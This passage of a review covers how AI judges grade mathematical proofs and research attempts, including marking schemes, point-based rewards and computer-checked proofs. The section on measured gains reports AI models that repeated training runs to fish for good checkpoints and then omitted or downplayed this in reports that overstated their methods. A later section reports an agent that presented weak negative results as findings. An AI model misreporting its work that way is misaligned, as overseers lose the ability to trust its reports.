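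*Do Before You Judge* also reports that the technique raised the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging attempts at it correctly by about 0.35 on average, after adjusting for whether the attempt was right. Much of this increase follows from the method, because when a judge relies on its own answer, whether it judges correctly will tend to depend on whether that answer is right. The stronger correlation therefore does not by itself mean better grading, but it makes choosing a judge easier, because a test of how well a model solves problems then predicts how well it will judge.

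If a judge writes its own reference proof and the proof fails, the judge also has no reliable list of steps for grading partial progress. A marking scheme based on that proof could reward the same mistake that made it fail. Dang and colleagues did reduce a judge's error by showing it attempts from a solver that often failed, but they didn't present the attempts as correct.

### Marking schemes as a training reward

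A judge that can score partial progress is useful for training as well as testing, because a model can then learn from attempts that fall short. Qu and colleagues used marking schemes to train QED-Nano, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to write olympiad proofs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a scheme for each of about 5,000 problems. During training, QED-Nano wrote 16 proofs per problem, another model used the scheme to score each proof from 0 to 7, and the training favoured proofs that scored above the average for that problem.

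For this purpose, it is fine for a judge to be too generous as long as it is equally generous to every attempt at a problem. Adding 2 points to all 16 scores doesn't change how far each score is from their average. The researchers therefore compared possible judges by the error in those differences rather than in the scores themselves.

When the prompt required the judge to follow the marking scheme strictly, its error on human-graded MathArena proofs was 1.21 points, compared with 1.43 when the prompt treated the scheme as advice. The researchers then compared judges of different sizes on proofs like those in the training, using Gemini 3 Pro's scores as the standard. GPT-OSS-20B had an error of 1.19, and GPT-OSS-120B, which is six times as large, had an error of 1.16. With a detailed scheme, the larger model's extra ability apparently made little difference. Judges still needed some minimum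 ability, since the Qwen3 models the researchers tried could not reliably apply every part of a scheme.

Adding a reference solution to the scheme made the judges slightly worse, raising the smaller model's error to 1.26. Most judges in ProofBench had shown the same pattern. Once a judge has the list of steps, a full solution may mainly add text to read, or encourage it to look for that particular argument.

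The table shows the results as percentages of the available points or, for IMO-AnswerBench, of correct final answers. Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitating proofs by a much larger model | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After training with marking schemes (QED-Nano) | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
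| QED-Nano, combining many attempts | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7 | 66.7 | 83.2 |

Training with schemes added about 12 points on ProofBench and 10 on IMO-AnswerBench, but almost nothing on IMO-ProofBench. One possible reason is that IMO-ProofBench uses the four-score scale of Luong and colleagues, which gives little credit for progress short of a solution, while ProofBench gives credit for the kind of progress the model was trained to make. This can't fully explain the difference, because IMO-AnswerBench gives no partial credit and scores there still rose. Training the starting model directly with schemes, without the imitation stage, raised its scores on both proof benchmarks.

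A model trained against a judge might learn to get higher scores without writing better proofs. An experienced human evaluator read a sample of QED-Nano's proofs and found no clear sign of this. The evaluator agreed with the automatic scores on most problems, though the automatic grader occasionally gave slightly higher ones. The one large disagreement was over a long calculation for an IMO 2025 problem, which the evaluator rejected because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps.

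The comparison doesn't include a model trained in the same way on right-or-wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from partial credit. The researchers had removed the problems that the starting model never solved. At least one of 16 attempts succeeded on 97% to 98% of the remaining problems, so the model could usually have learned something from right-or-wrong verdicts.

### Rewarding each point the attempt reaches

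Partial credit should matter most when every attempt fails. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, tested this case. They break a reference solution into intermediate results, or points, the last of which is the final answer. If φ(s) is the number of these points that a partial solution s has reached, then

reward for a segment = φ(after the segment) − φ(before it)

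This is like measuring progress by the change in completion probability, except that it uses a count of steps instead of a probability. Counting points requires no sampled completions, only one reading by a judge that has the reference. A false or useless segment earns zero, not a negative reward, on the grounds that the solver can always go back to an earlier result.

Counting points alone would create a bad incentive. Suppose the reference has ten points. An attempt that reaches nine but not the answer would earn 9, while one that reaches the answer by a different path might earn only 1. To prevent this, the method counts a point as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it. Every point leads to the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the answer earns all ten. Fu and colleagues prove that if some strategy always reaches the answer, the best strategies under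 this reward are exactly those that always do.

The advantage should grow with the length of the problem. If a solver completes each of n independent steps with probability 0.8, it completes all of them 17% of the time when n is 8, but only 0.5% of the time when n is 24. With 24 steps, a reward for the final answer alone carries almost no information.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on artificial word problems that take different numbers of steps to solve. The table gives the model's success rate after equal amounts of training.

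| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| Final answer only | 68% | 8% | 9% |
| Logical consistency of each segment | 33% | 8% | 8% |
| Points reached, one reward per attempt | 76% | 33% | 9% |
| Points reached, one reward per segment | 65% | 42% | 19% |

In the row for logical consistency, a Gemini model judged whether each segment made sense, without matching it to a reference. Rewarding consistency in this way was barely better than no training on the longer problems, because a solver can write any number of consistent segments without getting closer to the answer. Rewarding the points reached worked much better at length 16, although both methods used an AI judge.

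The judge still has to recognise the points in free-form text. To choose a prompt for it, Fu and colleagues gave the solver increasingly long openings of reference solutions and measured how often it then succeeded. They picked the prompt whose step counts best followed those success rates. Its counts had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the success rates, compared with 0.77 for an ordinary grading prompt. The chosen prompt was certain to have some advantage because they selected it by this criterion, but the correlation is high enough to show that counting reference steps can approximate completion probability fairly well, at least for one solver continuing from the reference's own path.

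The results on real competition problems were mixed. After training on one large set, the model had a success rate of 38% on HMMT 2025, an American student competition, with the point-based reward and 35% with a reward for final answers only. On AIME 2025, the point-based reward did worse, at 54% compared with 56%.

The method did better on problems chosen to be almost impossible for the model. Fu and colleagues selected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 16 tries, so a reward for final answers gave it almost nothing to learn from. Training on the points reached worked better than any other method they tried, including POPE, which starts the model off with part of a solution.

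Training with shorter attempts worked at least as well as training with longer ones. The researchers trained one model with a limit of 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) per attempt and another with a limit of 8,000, then tested both with 16,000. The 8,000-token model learned to stop early and guess. The 4,000-token model could never finish during training, so guessing brought no reward and it could earn credit only by reaching intermediate results. Those results came from reference solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model.

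## Unusual approaches and problems with no known solution

A judge can grade an attempt by counting how many points of a reference solution it reaches, as long as the attempt follows that solution. An attempt that takes another route may reach none of those points and still be nearly finished. The judge then has to understand the problem to work out what the unfamiliar steps are worth.

### Crediting steps or results

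Suppose the task is to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to 100 so that none of them divides another. Choosing 51 to 100 gives 50 numbers. The usual proof that 50 is the maximum starts by writing each number as a power of 2 times an odd number, such as 12 = 4 × 3 and 48 = 16 × 3. If two numbers have the same odd part, the smaller divides the larger, so a valid choice contains at most one number for each of the 50 odd numbers up to 100.

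Two invented marking schemes both give 1 point for the example of 51 to 100, but they divide the other 6 points differently. The first gives points for steps: 2 for writing each number as a power of 2 times an odd part, 1 for counting the odd parts, and 3 for showing that at most one chosen number has each odd part. The second gives points for the upper limit the contestant proves: 2 for 75 or lower, 3 for 67 or lower, and 6 for 50.

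| Attempt | Points for steps | Points for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Writes each number as a power of 2 times an odd number, counts 50 odd parts, and stops | 3 | 0 |
| Pairs each odd number up to 49 with its double; each of the 25 pairs supplies at most one number, so the limit is at most 75 | 0 | 2 |
| Sorts the numbers into chains by tripling, such as 2, 6, 18, 54; each of the 67 chains supplies at most one number, so the limit is at most 67 | 0 | 3 |

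The first scheme gives nothing to the two attempts that prove something. The second rewards them but ranks the tripling attempt higher, although the doubling attempt is much closer to a full proof. If the contestant keeps doubling, the pair 3, 6 grows into the chain 3, 6, 12, 24, 48, 96. There are exactly 50 such chains, which completes the proof. Tripling cannot give a limit below 67, because 67 of the numbers are not multiples of 3 and each starts its own chain. A judge can see which attempt is closer only by carrying both ideas further than the contestants did.

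AI-written marking schemes tend to give credit for steps. The experts who reviewed such schemes for Ma and colleagues cited Problem 1 from the 2024 United States Emergent Mathematicians Olympiad, for which the AI-written schemes divided the partial credit among the steps of the official solution. The contest's own scheme, by Evan Chen, awarded partial credit for the strength of the bound the contestant had justified. The reviewers thought a model could not anticipate other strategies without explicit examples. They suggested prompting it to combine the two kinds of credit, for instance by offering up to 4 points for steps towards a bound and 2 points for proving a weaker one.

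### Judges that may depart from the scheme

In the ProofBench tests, o3 graded better when the prompt let it depart from the marking scheme, but weaker judges did better with a strict prompt. Ma and colleagues conclude that only stronger models can reliably match an unfamiliar derivation to the right checkpoint.

Their figures also allow a simpler explanation:

| Judge | Bias, flexible | Bias, strict | Kendall's tau, flexible | Kendall's tau, strict |
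|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.01 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.63 | +0.32 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The strict prompt lowered every judge's scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points on average. This makes scores more accurate if the judge was too generous and less accurate if it had no bias, regardless of how well the judge handles unusual approaches. All three judges also ranked the proofs slightly less accurately under the strict prompt. The differences are small and may be noise, but they don't suggest that the weaker judges misused their freedom to credit other routes.

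A judge can also decide separately whether an attempt matches the checkpoints and whether it proves the theorem. In *PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an AI system for research mathematics, GPT-6-Astra made both judgments on six systems' attempts to prove 51 published results in applied mathematics. For each result, it was given a reference proof and a list of checkpoints that the solvers could not see. If the reference proof goes from A to B to C, a valid proof that reaches C through D counts as complete even though it never establishes B.

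In practice, the two verdicts seem to have agreed. The judge found 87 complete proofs among the 306 submissions, and exactly 87 submissions had a perfect score, which requires full marks on every checkpoint and no deductions for other gaps. The counts also match for each of the six systems. Perhaps the systems rarely found a different route, or the judge accepted their different steps as equivalent to the checkpoints, which its instructions allowed. But the counts would also match if the judge failed every valid proof that it could not match to the checkpoints.

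### Correct answers missing from the reference

Omissions from a reference are easier to study in short factual answers, because people can look up the facts. Many question collections list acceptable answers, and a judge that sees only the list may reject a correct answer missing from it. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examined 26 answers that were marked wrong in one collection but that human annotators found correct. Judges that saw only the reference answers gave them average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also received retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

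A judge that compared 624 answers with references accepted 5 wrong ones and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

Feng and colleagues built a grader on this principle. It accepts an answer that matches a reference and otherwise checks the answer against facts from Wikipedia. It searches using only the question, so the answer cannot influence which evidence it finds. On new questions, correct answers lost 0.08 points on average with this grader, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 with judges that saw only the references. It gave wrong answers 0.07 points on average, about the same as two of those judges but more than the strictest one, which gave 0.03.

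A judge of proofs can apply the first half of this method by trusting steps that match the reference. It can't look up the other steps, because no equivalent of Wikipedia lists which unfamiliar approaches to a new competition problem will work.

### Computer-checked proofs

If nobody has solved a problem, there is no reference solution. A computer can still check a complete proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so no judge has to assess the argument.

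Several recent solutions of famous problems came with proofs that a computer can check. The Euler equations describe how a fluid without internal friction flows, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up", after a finite time. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao reports that Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu have proved that it can, even with no outside force acting on the fluid. They had a lot of help from AI and wrote both a readable proof and a Lean version. Tao ranks this and other new results by how "digested" they are, since mathematicians may take much longer to understand a proof than a computer takes to check it.

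Lean can check a lemma as reliably as a theorem, but the check doesn't show whether the lemma is useful. The irrelevant remark about triangles in the five-point problem would pass. In September 2026, another group presented a candidate for Euler blowup found with a neural network. Tao (2026) called it promising, and the group had formalised some of the properties it would need. But they had not proved that the candidate was stable, and Tao warned that doing so might still take enormous effort. The formalised properties are correct, but they don't show how hard the rest of the proof is.

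A computer also accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement. In one task, Miao and colleagues ask for a property of one of two closely related sequences. A flawless proof about the other sequence would not answer the question, and someone who understands the question has to notice the difference.

### Marking schemes written before the attempts

People who know a field can often describe what would count as progress on an open problem before they see any attempts. Miao and colleagues did this for six open problems, most of them about how fast methods for finding the minimum of a function can work. They adapted the 0-to-7 scale of Ma and colleagues:

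| Score | What the attempt achieves |
|---|---|
| 0 | No result that anyone can confirm and that addresses the task |
| 1–2 | A few correct observations |
| 3–4 | A substantial partial result, with an essential part missing |
| 5–6 | The core result, with small gaps that look repairable |
| 7 | A complete answer of a kind that the question allows |

Each problem also has its own criteria. One problem asks how slowly BFGS, a standard minimisation method, can converge near the minimum. A complete answer needs a bound that holds for every run and an example that attains it. A submission that proved only the bound received 4 points, and one that also constructed the example received 7.

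The AI judge, again GPT-6-Astra, agreed closely with the human reviewers. It gave 13 of the 18 submissions the same score and missed the other five by one point, for a mean absolute error of 0.28. Giving every submission 3 points would have produced an error of 1.4. The judge did worse on a second set of attempts, made by five weakened versions of the system on one of the problems. It scored these 1.2 points too high on average.

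Close agreement shows that a judge and a human can apply the same scheme in the same way, but it does not show that the scheme measures the distance to a solution. The scheme's writers could see that the BFGS question had two parts, but they couldn't know how hard the second would be. An attempt with "an essential part missing" may need another week of work, or it may rest on an idea that can never supply that part. A scheme like this mainly measures how far an attempt goes beyond what researchers already knew.

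### Measured gains

Some research questions have a numerical outcome, so nobody has to estimate progress from a written argument. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports such a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method for training language models. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had described in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper neither model had seen. The human researchers' method turns feedback such as error messages into a detailed training signal.

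On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the method's slower training and excluding what was outside the task. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

The models' own reports gave a much better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report omitted its own. Both reports also described the new mechanisms at length, although they did little. A judge who read only the reports would probably have given both models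 too much credit, so the measurement helped only because people checked how the models had produced their numbers.

Grading by measured gains can also under-credit an attempt that is on the right track. A later model, Fable 5.1, tried to implement the method from the human paper, which it had probably seen during training, but gave up after several negative experiments. Although the method was known to work, someone who knew only those results would have had little reason to advise the model to continue.

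These percentages will soon be out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

### Graders with an unpublished answer

A problem may look open to everyone except a few people who have solved it but not yet published. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used two such problems, the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

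They clearly rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the programming without help and had proposed research directions much like the authors' own. But it dismissed its ideas after testing them only on small or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as findings. The authors had spent months on the same questions, so they were well placed to see how little such tests could show.

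The agent had also sent its drafts to AI reviewers, as its instructions required. In dozens of rounds, none recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the authors later found. Judges without a solution could therefore tell that the papers fell short. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction.

The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach, just as a judge with a reference solution can favor the approach it uses. Reviewers who don't know the answer also disagree with each other. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

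### Recognising progress before the problem is solved

Some progress on an open problem is clear immediately, whatever the final answer turns out to be. In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation* (2014), Tao modified the Navier–Stokes equations, which add internal friction to the Euler equations. The modified equations obey the same energy law and essentially all the same general estimates as the originals, but their solutions can blow up. No one can therefore prove from those estimates and the energy law alone that solutions of the original equations never blow up, because the same argument would apply to the modified equations, for which the conclusion is false. A judge who knows Tao's result can reject any such argument without looking for the mistake.

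It is harder to know in advance whether a weaker result is a step towards the full one. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to construct blowup in fluid equations by adding ever finer ripples to a flow, each amplified by the larger motion around it, but their results needed an outside force that was not smooth. In September 2026, Alpöge and Buckmaster extended the approach to a smooth force for several equations, including Euler's (Tao, 2026).

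Before then, an expert could confirm that the earlier theorems were true and new, but that did not settle whether the rough force was a temporary weakness or a permanent limit of the method. That question is like asking whether doubling or tripling can get the limit down to 50. Tao described the approach as one of the major promising ones, but he wrote this just after it had succeeded. He called the other group's approach, which used a neural network to search for a numerical candidate, the more "mainstream" one.

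Expectations about whether humans or AI would solve the problem also changed within months. In June, *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported on results that seemed to favour a more human path over AI. On 3 September, with the problems still open, Tao (2026) thought it increasingly realistic that a solution would come mainly from AI. The smooth-force result, obtained with significant use of AI, appeared within a week.

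Experts can also miss the value of an attempt for many years. In 1952, the German schoolteacher Kurt Heegner published a proof of a conjecture that goes back to Gauss. The conjecture states that, among the number systems obtained by adding the square root of a negative whole number to the ordinary fractions, exactly nine have unique factorisation into primes. Number theorists believed that the proof had a serious gap, partly because Heegner relied on an older textbook that contained unproved claims, and they largely ignored it.

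Alan Baker and Harold Stark each proved the conjecture in the 1960s. Stark then went back to Heegner's paper and found that the gap was minor and easy to fill. On the 0-to-7 scale, experts had treated a proof worth about 6 points as worth almost nothing. Heegner had died in 1965, before anyone corrected the mistake. Stark's own proof had much in common with Heegner's, so he had something close to a reference solution when he read the paper. The case is unusual because most rejected proofs of famous conjectures are wrong, so experts have little reason to reread them.
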